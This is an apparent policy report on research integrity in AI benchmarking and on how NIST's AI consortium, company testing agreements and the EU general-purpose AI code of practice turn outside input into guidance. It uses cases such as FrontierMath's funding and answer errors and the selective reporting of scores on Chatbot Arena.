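A hospital that buys a model because of its accuracy score needs someone other than the seller to check that score. Universities routinely check other people's results, and this is probably the most useful thing academic members could do in a consortium about measurement. There is plenty of this work to do. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models and wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge".

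Research integrity in AI testing comes down to five requirements:

- Reproducible results. Another team that runs the same test on the same model gets about the same score.
- Construct validity. The test measures what it claims to measure, so a high score on a "reasoning" test is good evidence that the model can reason.
- Disclosed interests. Readers can see who paid for the test and who had access to it.
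- Outside review. People with no stake in the result examine the method.
- Freedom to publish. The testers can report an unwelcome result without asking anyone's permission.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, has had trouble with all of these except freedom to publish. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private so that developers could not train their models on them. A model gets one point for each correct final answer, regardless of its working.

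OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all except 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to create the problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, Fortune (2025) reported. But Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it did not tell many of them.

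Epoch kept the right to test any model and publish the score, and it used that right on a model from its sponsor, OpenAI. OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% for o3, but Epoch got about 10% when it tested the public version, in results dated 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems. None of these would be dishonest, but a reader who saw only the 25% figure could not have known which conditions produced it.

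Epoch could not share the problems and answers with other people unless OpenAI agreed in writing, which made outside review difficult, and the answers needed review. In May 2026 an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of an original 350:

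(135 + 12) ÷ 350 = 42%

If a third of the official answers were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%. Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The benchmark had therefore been more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

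Correct answers do not settle construct validity either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how well benchmarks that check only final answers test mathematical reasoning, since a model may get the right number through pattern-matching or a shortcut. One remedy is to grade the whole argument. In June 2026, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers released the problems, the AI solutions and the referees' reports, so anyone can dispute a grade. However, grading proofs takes far more expert time than checking a number, and published problems are of little use in later tests. University groups had built three of the four AI systems tested, so academics were among both the contestants and the judges.

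### The House letter and RAND

On 14 December 2023, before the consortium had admitted anyone, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, raised concerns about the quality of AI safety research in a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved in response to expert criticism, according to a press release from Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and that good tests of trustworthiness could take years to develop.

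NIST's new AI Safety Institute was preparing to fund outside research, separately from the consortium. Six House lawmakers wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and they asked for a briefing on how it would choose recipients. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* lists the kinds of work they did not want NIST to support, including invalid evaluation methods and research that companies keep secret.

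They asked partly because NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice, committee spokesperson Heather Vaughan told Politico. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* adds that NIST did not mention these plans at a public session on 17 November or a staff briefing on 11 December.

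The letter did not name the two groups. Politico identified one as the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy specialist at a technology company. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this, and RAND did not respond to questions about a partnership. NIST would not say whether it had discussed RAND with the committee. Its spokesperson said that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". NIST told Wired that it would respond to the letter "through the appropriate channels". Five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked for outside advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models, but Wired could not establish whether the letter had prompted this.

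RAND's critics objected mainly to its funding. Open Philanthropy's grant page *RAND Corporation* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent as RAND's president, Jason Matheny, saw fit, after an earlier $5.5 million on similar terms. Open Philanthropy's money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that some AI researchers accuse of exaggerating catastrophic risks. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, also objected to RAND's links with Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter is openly partisan and mostly about alleged censorship. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, had answered criticism of its part in the order by saying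 that RAND exists to do research and share it. He was not talking about the NIST grant.

The complaint about competition seems stronger than the complaint about RAND. When an agency picks recipients privately, other researchers have no chance to offer something better, whoever the recipients are. RAND's funding is a reason to check its work, but not evidence that the work is wrong. The House letter criticized RAND more directly in its footnotes, citing a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review.

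One of Politico's unnamed sources went further and said that people who study existential risk from AI used no benchmarks at all. That charge is harder to defend now. NAAIMES (2026), a good-practice guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, refers readers to both NIST's draft and a protocol from METR for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). METR is an AI safety research group that joined the consortium in 2024.

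### Benchmarks that passed peer review

Peer review would have fixed less than the House letter implied. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading peer-reviewed conferences. They recruited 29 specialists to record what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored the answers.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

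The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers, which people relying on its score may well need it to handle.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A company could advertise its model as better than another because it answered 52 of 100 questions correctly and the other answered 48. But if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

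These percentages depend on judgement, since a single specialist read most of the papers. When two people independently read a sample of 46, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024. Even allowing generously for error, a benchmark from a respected conference may have no statistics and no argument for its validity.

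### What universities offered and what they can check

The review by Bean and colleagues is a good example of what universities can contribute. Researchers at Oxford led it, with co-authors at other universities and Britain's AI Security Institute. Finding faults in the field's own work took a lot of expert labour, which few companies would have much reason to pay for.

When the consortium launched, some universities made fairly concrete offers on NIST's page of member statements. Percy Liang and Daniel Ho of Stanford cited the university's "long history of defining benchmarks", most recently HELM, which runs many language models through the same tests. The University of Southern California offered testbeds for evaluation and decades of experience in engineering safety. Iowa State wanted to design "verifiable ways" to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Pittsburgh offered knowledge of education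 and healthcare, and one of Oklahoma's two entries came from an institute that studies AI for weather and climate.

Many of the other statements expressed only general support. None of the universities mentioned repeating companies' tests or being independent of companies, which are arguably the best reasons to include universities.

A company can test its own model well, but outsiders see only the results it chooses to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models. The ranking's operators let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and then submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own models and found that submitting several versions helped even when the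 versions were identical or nearly so.

A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can overstate the model's performance through luck alone. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. On average, the best score will be about 15 points too high. Readers who see only that score can't correct for the error, but they could if they saw all ten. A university laboratory could test every company's models under the same rules and publish all the scores.

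Universities can also examine the government's own methods. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent NIST their findings on how reliably AI agents perform, to help improve its draft guide. The public consultation was open to anyone, so a university may not need a consortium seat to offer this kind of criticism. Organisations that are not universities, such as Epoch AI, can offer it too.

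### Money and careers

Universities are useful as checkers only if they can risk displeasing the companies they check. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers rose from 0.6% of those at top AI conferences in 1998 to 9% in 2022, though public and non-profit bodies were still the main funders. Papers funded by large technology companies were cited more often. They were also more insular, which is similar to the House members' complaint about self-reference but concerns corporate-backed work.

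Companies support laboratories with free computing credits and early access to models or private data, as well as with money. A laboratory that uses these resources for its experiments may depend on the company as much as one that receives a grant, but a count of funded papers can easily miss this support.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that researchers' ties to industry were widespread but often undisclosed, and that industry-linked research leaned towards certain topics. The study could not determine whether companies had changed what researchers wanted to study or had supported those who already shared their interests. The figures for social media research may not apply to AI testing, but the incentives look similar.

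Careers are another possible source of influence. Tech Policy Press's account of the risks to NIST's integrity cites a report that NIST staff threatened to resign in March 2024 when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the institute. The staff were reportedly worried about Christiano's connections to effective altruism. The report relied on anonymous sources and concerned a government job, so it is weak evidence about universities. But universities hire from much the same pool of people, and a doctoral student who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to soften criticism of it, a conflict that disclosure forms do not cover.

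### Access to the models

Independent researchers also need access to the models they test. Outside evaluators typically get limited access to a model, limited technical information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). These limits raise the risk of a false negative, in which evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability it has. For instance, if the company leaves its safety filters on, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the model can't do something or merely refuses to.

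Time matters for a simpler reason. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance that evaluators see no success at all depends on how many attempts they can make:

- 50 attempts: 0.98^50 ≈ 36%
- 200 attempts: 0.98^200 ≈ 2%

With a few days of access, a careful team could honestly report that it had found nothing.

Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders deep access. Outsiders could leak trade secrets, although *Expanding External Access* describes this as unlikely, and helping them takes staff time. Other industries handle similar problems by dividing sensitive duties among several people or appointing someone to liaise with the outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access* proposes a set of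 access levels to fill this gap.

A university that joins the US consortium still has to ask an AI company for access, and the company may prefer to grant it to an evaluator it expects to be friendly.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Many researchers would reply that expertise and industry ties are hard to separate, because the people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) criticises that influence but accepts that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get. Good tests are also expensive. Epoch approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and a ban on industry money might have prevented the FrontierMath benchmark from being made. On this view, it is sensible to let people with industry ties take part, provided they declare them.

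Epoch's record partly supports this. It accepted funding from OpenAI and still published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had announced. Readers who know about the funding can weigh it against that result.

*The Risks of Industry Influence* reports that scientists disclose competing interests inconsistently. Most know that they should report payments and shares, but they disagree about whether past funding, special access to data or joint work also counts. The paper suggests that journals audit old articles for undisclosed interests and penalise those who hide them, if necessary by retracting the article. At FrontierMath, the disclosure came after the mathematicians had done their work, too late for them to decide whether to take part on those terms.

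Even prompt and complete disclosure has limits. Telling the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement would not have changed who owned the problems or who could inspect the answers. A declaration at the end of a paper can warn readers about that paper, but not about studies that nobody did. If companies mostly support research on how well their models perform, and seldom on how the models affect the people they screen, the evidence as a whole could be lopsided even if every paper were honest and fully disclosed its company support. An agency relying on that evidence faces much the same problem whether the companies changed researchers' views or chose researchers whose views they already liked.

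*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* points out that funders can use disclosures of industry ties to direct money to independent researchers, and editors can use them to find independent reviewers. NIST could similarly let experts with industry ties help design a test, then ask a laboratory without such ties to repeat it. It would first need to know which members have these ties, but its application form has no question about who funds them.

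## How members' work becomes government guidance

A university may find that a company's test score is unreliable, and nurses may know that a warning system goes off too often. Neither affects official guidance until someone at NIST writes it into a document. NIST publishes its drafts but very little about the discussions behind them, so outsiders can follow the last steps much better than the first.

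### From a named employee to a standard

Suppose a housing charity discovers that landlords' screening programs learn from eviction records that include cases the tenant won. It wants anyone who publishes such a dataset to state whether those cases are in it. If the charity belongs to the consortium, its request would take roughly this route:

1. The charity names an analyst in its agreement with NIST.
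2. The analyst joins one of the consortium's task groups and proposes adding the question to a template for describing datasets.
3. NIST's staff decide whether to put the question in a draft.
4. NIST publishes the draft, and anyone can comment on it, member or not.
5. NIST revises the draft and either publishes it as voluntary guidance or hands it to a private standards body.
6. A company decides to use the template and answers the question.

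NIST's public descriptions of the consortium do not mention votes, and NIST staff control the text. NIST prepares preliminary standards, which it calls "zero drafts", for a standards body. These reflect what outsiders send in, but NIST says they "ultimately will be NIST proposals". The first to get past the outline stage, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has two named authors. *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of NIST slides (Tabassi, 2024), listed one of them, Amironesei, among the agency's federal staff.

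How much the charity has gained can depend on whether the draft template says that a dataset's publisher "shall" or "should" answer the question. A company that leaves the answer blank can still claim to follow the standard if the word is "should", but not if it is "shall". Even "shall" creates no legal duty, because using the standard is voluntary.

NIST plans to send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the text and the international subcommittee accepts it, the text will go through the usual negotiations, in which NIST will be "just one voice among many", Amironesei and Dunietz write. The charity's seat in the consortium does not give it a place in those negotiations, so it would have to argue for its question again or hope that NIST does.

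Consortium membership may add little influence over a zero draft, even at the start. NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes an outline, takes comments on it and only then writes a draft. Any organisation can also offer to host a listening session for NIST's staff. A member might get more of the drafters' time, but a non-member can still reach them before they have settled on an approach. Membership matters more when NIST starts writing a document without a public outline.

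Public comments also become part of the public record, unlike suggestions made in a task group, so anyone can compare what a group asked for in its comments with what NIST later wrote. NIST still promises on the renamed consortium's main page that the work "will be open and transparent", even though only members get the full list of activities.

### The working groups of 2024

The consortium began with five working groups, which Tabassi listed as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images or sound that AI produces), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Their job was to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of President Biden's executive order, so the White House had largely chosen the subjects before members joined. Several of the documents were due by late July 2024, less than six months after the launch.

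An organisation could join more than one group. The LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, announced that people from its community had joined all five. This gave it a chance to spot issues that came up in several groups, which would be hard for a charity with one policy analyst.

When the members first met in person, in December 2024, they presented three pieces of work, according to NIST:

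- findings on a voluntary reporting template, which organisations could use to share how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering what a model can do, who might misuse it and how to run the evaluation
- an assessment of how to protect models against deliberate misuse, including models that companies offer as an online service

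These are the clearest outputs of the original consortium, because NIST presented them as members' work. But its account describes each in only one sentence and does not name the organisations responsible, so readers cannot tell whether a university, a charity or a software company produced any of the findings, or whether NIST used them. The reporting template was meant to accompany guidance that NIST had finished in July, so the template could affect how organisations used the guidance but not its content.

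Individuals could also contribute to guidance by joining a NIST team. Tabassi listed Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence was a member, as an "associate" on a team led by Reva Schwartz. This makes it more likely that Chowdhury helped write the evaluation plan for ARIA, NIST's programme for testing AI in use, from inside the agency rather than through a working group. Outsiders who work alongside the drafters probably have more influence than those who send suggestions, but NIST chooses who gets that role.

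After the December meeting, the consortium had almost no public presence until it reemerged in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported then that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may have kept working during that time, but the public had no way to judge the results.

NIST's staff kept consulting outsiders. They announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 and had released outlines of both planned standards for comment by September. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) covered the documentation of datasets and models, and its *Outline* (2025) covered testing. NIST took comments on the testing outline until 12 September for use in a first draft. NIST could therefore get advice from companies, universities and advocacy groups without an active consortium, which makes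 it harder to say what the consortium adds.

### The six task groups of 2026

NIST replaced the five working groups with six task groups. NIST described their work as follows:

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Tools for deciding whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts in ARIA |
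| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A list of gaps, barriers and open questions in AI evaluation, in order of priority |
| BENGAL | Research with the intelligence agencies' research funder on making language models reliable enough for analysts |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, whole systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Exchange of methods for measuring these risks, restarted from the earlier consortium |

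The group on evaluation methods seems to offer the best opportunity to members that do not build AI. It is the only group for which NIST specifically promised to use input from a range of organisation types, sectors and roles. It will also help to set priorities. A union that wants testers to count interruptions per shift needs to raise this before the testers choose what to measure. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have separate groups.

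NIST's May 2026 notice also named areas in which the consortium might work, including health care, law enforcement and the monitoring of AI systems after release, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Civil rights organizations and unions know a good deal about all three, but none of the six groups is devoted to any of them.

The task groups probably had little influence on the documentation draft. NIST released it in July 2026, and the consortium was not due to resume full work until August. Comments closed on 16 September, which left the groups about six weeks to discuss the text. They could have more influence on the testing standard, for which NIST had published only an outline by the end of July.

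### What changed in the Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is the best document for tracing outside influence, because NIST published a draft, a list of commenters and a final version. It accompanies the AI Risk Management Framework and covers the risks of AI systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST posted the draft on 29 April 2024 and accepted comments until 2 June. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, did not publish the request for comments until 7 May, so organisations that relied on it had less than four weeks to respond.

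NIST lists 82 submissions. They came from companies such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, from trade associations, universities and AI safety groups, and from civil society organisations including Data & Society, Public Knowledge and Queer in AI. No union is on the list. NIST published the final text on 26 July, less than eight weeks after the deadline, while its staff were also finishing other documents under the executive order.

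| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 | Evidence of outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 12 | 12 | None visible |
| Suggested actions | Over 400 | Just over 200 | Cause unknown |
| Separate category for work and the labour market | No | No | Numerous groups asked for it |
| Separate category for data degradation | No | No | The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for it |
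| Threat modelling as a suggested action | No | Yes | An academic commentator welcomed it, but who prompted it is unknown |

The biggest change was in the number of suggested actions. The draft had over 400, filling about 50 pages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The final version has just over 200, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Companies had an obvious interest in a shorter list, but so did any hospital that planned to follow it. NIST's staff may also have merged repetitive actions. Without NIST's reasons for the cut, outsiders can't tell whose comments influenced it.

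It is clearer which suggestions were refused. Numerous groups suggested a category for risks to the labour market and the workplace, according to Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. She told Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, that the suggestion had "unfortunately been ignored". No union is on the list of commenters, so if anyone made this case in the public comments, it was other organisations. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute could have made it in the working group on generative AI, but no public record shows whether it did.

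In a public comment, EPIC asked NIST to add data degradation, which happens when AI-generated material gets into the training data for later models. NIST did not make it a separate category, even though EPIC was also a member of the consortium.

Newman was pleased that the final version included threat modelling, which means working out who might attack or misuse a system and how. This is the best candidate for a change that came from outside the companies, though a security company could have wanted it just as much. Berkeley was not on the February 2024 member list, so even if its researchers persuaded NIST, they may have done so entirely through public comments.

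The civil society groups EPIC, Data & Society, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI belonged to the consortium and also sent NIST public comments on the draft. If NIST had adopted an idea from one of these groups, the comments could have shown that the group asked for it, but not that its consortium membership made any difference.

The Profile also drew on work from outside the consortium. NIST set up a Generative AI Public Working Group in June 2023, eight months before it announced the consortium's members. NIST thanked that group in the draft's acknowledgements, along with NIST staff and guest researchers. Some people may have belonged to both the working group and the consortium, which would make the two bodies' contributions even harder to separate.

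Guidance can also match a member's request without being a result of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) joined the consortium in January 2024. In public comments the next month, CDT (2024) argued that managing the risks of generative AI should be part of general AI governance, without a separate framework. NIST partly met this request by tying the Profile closely to its general framework. But Biden's order had already told NIST to write a companion to that framework, as NIST's *Generative AI* explains, so NIST would have done this anyway.

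### Whole systems in the documentation draft

CDT has a better claim to have influenced the documentation draft. The 2025 outline covered datasets and models but left out whole AI systems. CDT objected that many of the most serious risks come from how a system's parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In tenant screening, for example, a model might produce a fairly accurate score while the landlord's software rejects everyone below an arbitrary cut-off, which a description of the model alone would not mention.

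CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to use them, or at least to acknowledge the subject's importance and make it a focus of future work. In the July 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz still excluded whole systems, saying there was too little literature to build a standard on. But they wrote that NIST had left the subject "to future work", and invited reviewers to suggest how the standard could cover parts such as safety filters without covering entire systems.

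NIST rejected CDT's main request and partly granted its second. The order of events is consistent with CDT having influenced NIST, but other commenters may have raised the same point, and NIST left the subject to future work rather than making it a focus. The task group on documentation cards could still take up the subject, since NIST has asked that group for templates covering whole systems.

CDT also wanted advice on how often to update documentation and how to adapt templates to an organisation's resources. The draft has sections on keeping documents up to date and keeping the work manageable. Companies would want such advice too. Richards (2025), commenting on the same outline for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted standards "grounded in operational realities".

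In the foreword, Amironesei and Dunietz report strong indications, "most notably from industry", that standard documentation would save time and speed up adoption. Industry is the only group they single out there as a source of support, though they discuss accountability and public trust later in the draft.

### Staff time, named participants and public statements

Members pay their own staff to take part. If one task group takes four hours a week, including reading, that comes to 192 hours over a 48-week year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. Following all six groups would take more than half of one person's time. A large AI company could easily absorb the cost, but a small charity might have to drop another campaign.

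NIST says a member's agreement must name every participant, including people who help with the research but never deal with NIST or other members. In July 2026 NIST was also holding back amendments to add new staff until it had finished the current round of changes to the agreements. NIST does not explain why everyone must be named, but it probably wants to know exactly who has accepted the agreement's terms on inventions and shared material.

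The rule makes it harder for a union to keep workers anonymous. A union could probably still pass on complaints it had collected for its own purposes. But if it asked nurses to try a new test on their ward, it would apparently have to name them in a contract with a federal agency, and nurses who feared their employer's reaction might refuse.

The limits on public statements are stricter. Under the 2026 amendment, a member may use set wording to say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science. The wording includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product, and a reference to two official notices. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and promises "appropriate action" against those who go beyond the wording. On social media, members may share only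 NIST's own posts about the consortium.

NIST most likely wants to avoid appearing to endorse members' products. If a company put "Member NIST AI Consortium" beside its product, buyers might think NIST had tested it, and NIST's reputation depends on not favouring one seller over another. Confidentiality may be a second reason, since an engineer is more likely to admit that a test failed if nobody in the room will post about it.

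Civil society groups had much more freedom in 2024, when NIST itself published members' statements of what they wanted from the consortium. UnidosUS could not publish those same hopes today without going beyond the set wording. The LF AI & Data Foundation also could not announce which working groups its people had joined, although its earlier announcement is one of the few outside accounts of the groups.

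The limit, as NIST words it, applies to statements about the consortium, so a member can presumably still criticise an AI company or send NIST a public comment on a published draft. But it needs permission to tell its supporters that it raised a problem in a task group and NIST turned it down. Unlike a company, which can judge the value of its seat privately, an advocacy group has to show donors and the people it speaks for that the work was worth doing. Public criticism may also be its only means of pressure, since it has no models or data to withhold.

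Members can submit opinion articles for clearance, but NIST does not give a deadline for its decision or grounds for refusing. A two-week delay could make an article about a new bill useless. An organisation might also soften its criticism to get an article cleared.

A narrower rule could deal with both of NIST's likely concerns. NIST could forbid members to use the consortium in advertising and require the disclaimer whenever they mention it. To protect frank discussion, it could let them report what people said in a meeting but not who said it. Members could then describe their own proposals and say whether NIST accepted them.

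### Company testing agreements and access before release

NIST's AI institute tests developers' models under its own agreements, and the consortium was separate from this work from the start. In slides that accompanied Tabassi's in June 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, listed direct testing of the most advanced models as a new government capability, focused initially on national security threats. She described the consortium separately, as a source of support.

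The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, set up the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group.

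The agreements' stated aims had changed since 2024, and NIST had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. They were now meant to support voluntary product improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". NIST's announcement gives the consortium no role in choosing the tests or judging the results.

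Giving so many organisations access to these models would be reckless, because a model without safeguards might explain how to make a weapon, and a leak could give away a developer's trade secrets. These are good reasons to restrict access to the models and the detailed results, but much weaker reasons to exclude members from decisions about which harms to test for and how often a model may fail before the government should object. NIST could consult members on both without showing them a model.

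The task groups on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security could influence how the institute tests, if institute staff use the groups' work. However, PolicyRisk reports that for research related to national security, NIST may set up separate groups within the consortium and decide at its sole discretion who joins. Those groups would also have extra security requirements. A university with cleared staff and secure laboratories might be admitted, but a civil rights group worried about wrongful suspicion would probably have to raise that concern from outside the group.

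## Whether broad membership changes results: evidence from comparable bodies

NIST publishes too little about its consortium for outsiders to tell whether the civil society members changed anything. Other bodies have left better records, and researchers have studied some of them for decades.

A member can change four kinds of result. Suppose a disability group joins a body that writes guidance on AI hiring systems:

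- The agenda changes if the body takes up a subject it would have skipped, such as video interviews that misread people with facial paralysis.
- The text changes if the guidance tells employers to test for this.
- Practice changes if employers run the test and stop using systems that fail it.
- Harm changes if fewer disabled applicants lose jobs they could have done.

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A member can get its knowledge into a text, but the text may not change what anyone does. Kallina and colleagues found that guidance documents recommend involving outsiders in AI development mostly to shift attention and power towards the people affected, but practitioners involve them mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers.

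### Why counting members proves so little

A member count measures none of these results. It shows who could have spoken, and sometimes not even that.

Comparing bodies that have many civil society members with bodies that have few is not a much better way to tell whether those members change results. In a hypothetical set of 20 standards bodies, ten have founders who want strict rules, and eight of those ten invite civil society groups. The other ten have founders who want lenient rules, and only two of them invite such groups. If the groups have no influence and the founders always get the rules they want, eight of the ten bodies with civil society members will have strict rules, compared with two of the ten without. A researcher who didn't know what the founders wanted would credit the members with the difference.

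*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that workers in Norway earned more at firms with worker representatives on the board. But those firms also tended to be larger and more unionised, and such firms pay more anyway. Once the researchers accounted for size and unionisation, having representatives on the board made little or no difference to pay.

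The error can also make broad membership look less effective than it is. If advocacy groups join the bodies that oversee the worst industries, their presence will correlate with bad results they did not cause.

Researchers have two main ways around this problem. They can look for a sudden change in the law that gave some organisations outside members and not others, for reasons unrelated to how those organisations behaved. Or they can follow one text from draft to draft and check who asked for each change. The AI cases allow only the second method, and its weakness is that several people may have asked for the same change.

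### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign and follow the code can presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025.

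According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting, including AI companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics. They could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The companies that build the models could also attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, which the Commission justified on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the AI Act itself gives these companies the leading role and everyone else a supporting one.

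Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, compares the company workshops with the larger meetings. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the companies on the reported workshop invitation list, so a little over 30 companies had this access, while about 350 other organisations did not. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Sources said that officials had promised to circulate minutes of the company workshops but never did.

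Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right by headcount, since developers were only about 30 of the 380 organisations, or 8%. But they could discuss the text directly with the people writing it.

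Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and much of its account comes from anonymous insiders. But the Commission's own description matches the group's main point, that only the model companies had regular workshops with the drafters.

The fight over fundamental rights is the best place to look for influence on the text. Civil society groups wanted companies to have to check whether their models could cause serious violations of rights, such as discrimination on a large scale. The drafts moved away from this, and the final text moved part of the way back:

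| Version | Treatment of fundamental rights |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Companies must assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a "systemic risk"; many other risks to rights are in a weaker, optional category |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the optional category |
| Final code, July 2025 | The four risks that every signatory must assess barely mention rights, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, and rights are among the types to consider |

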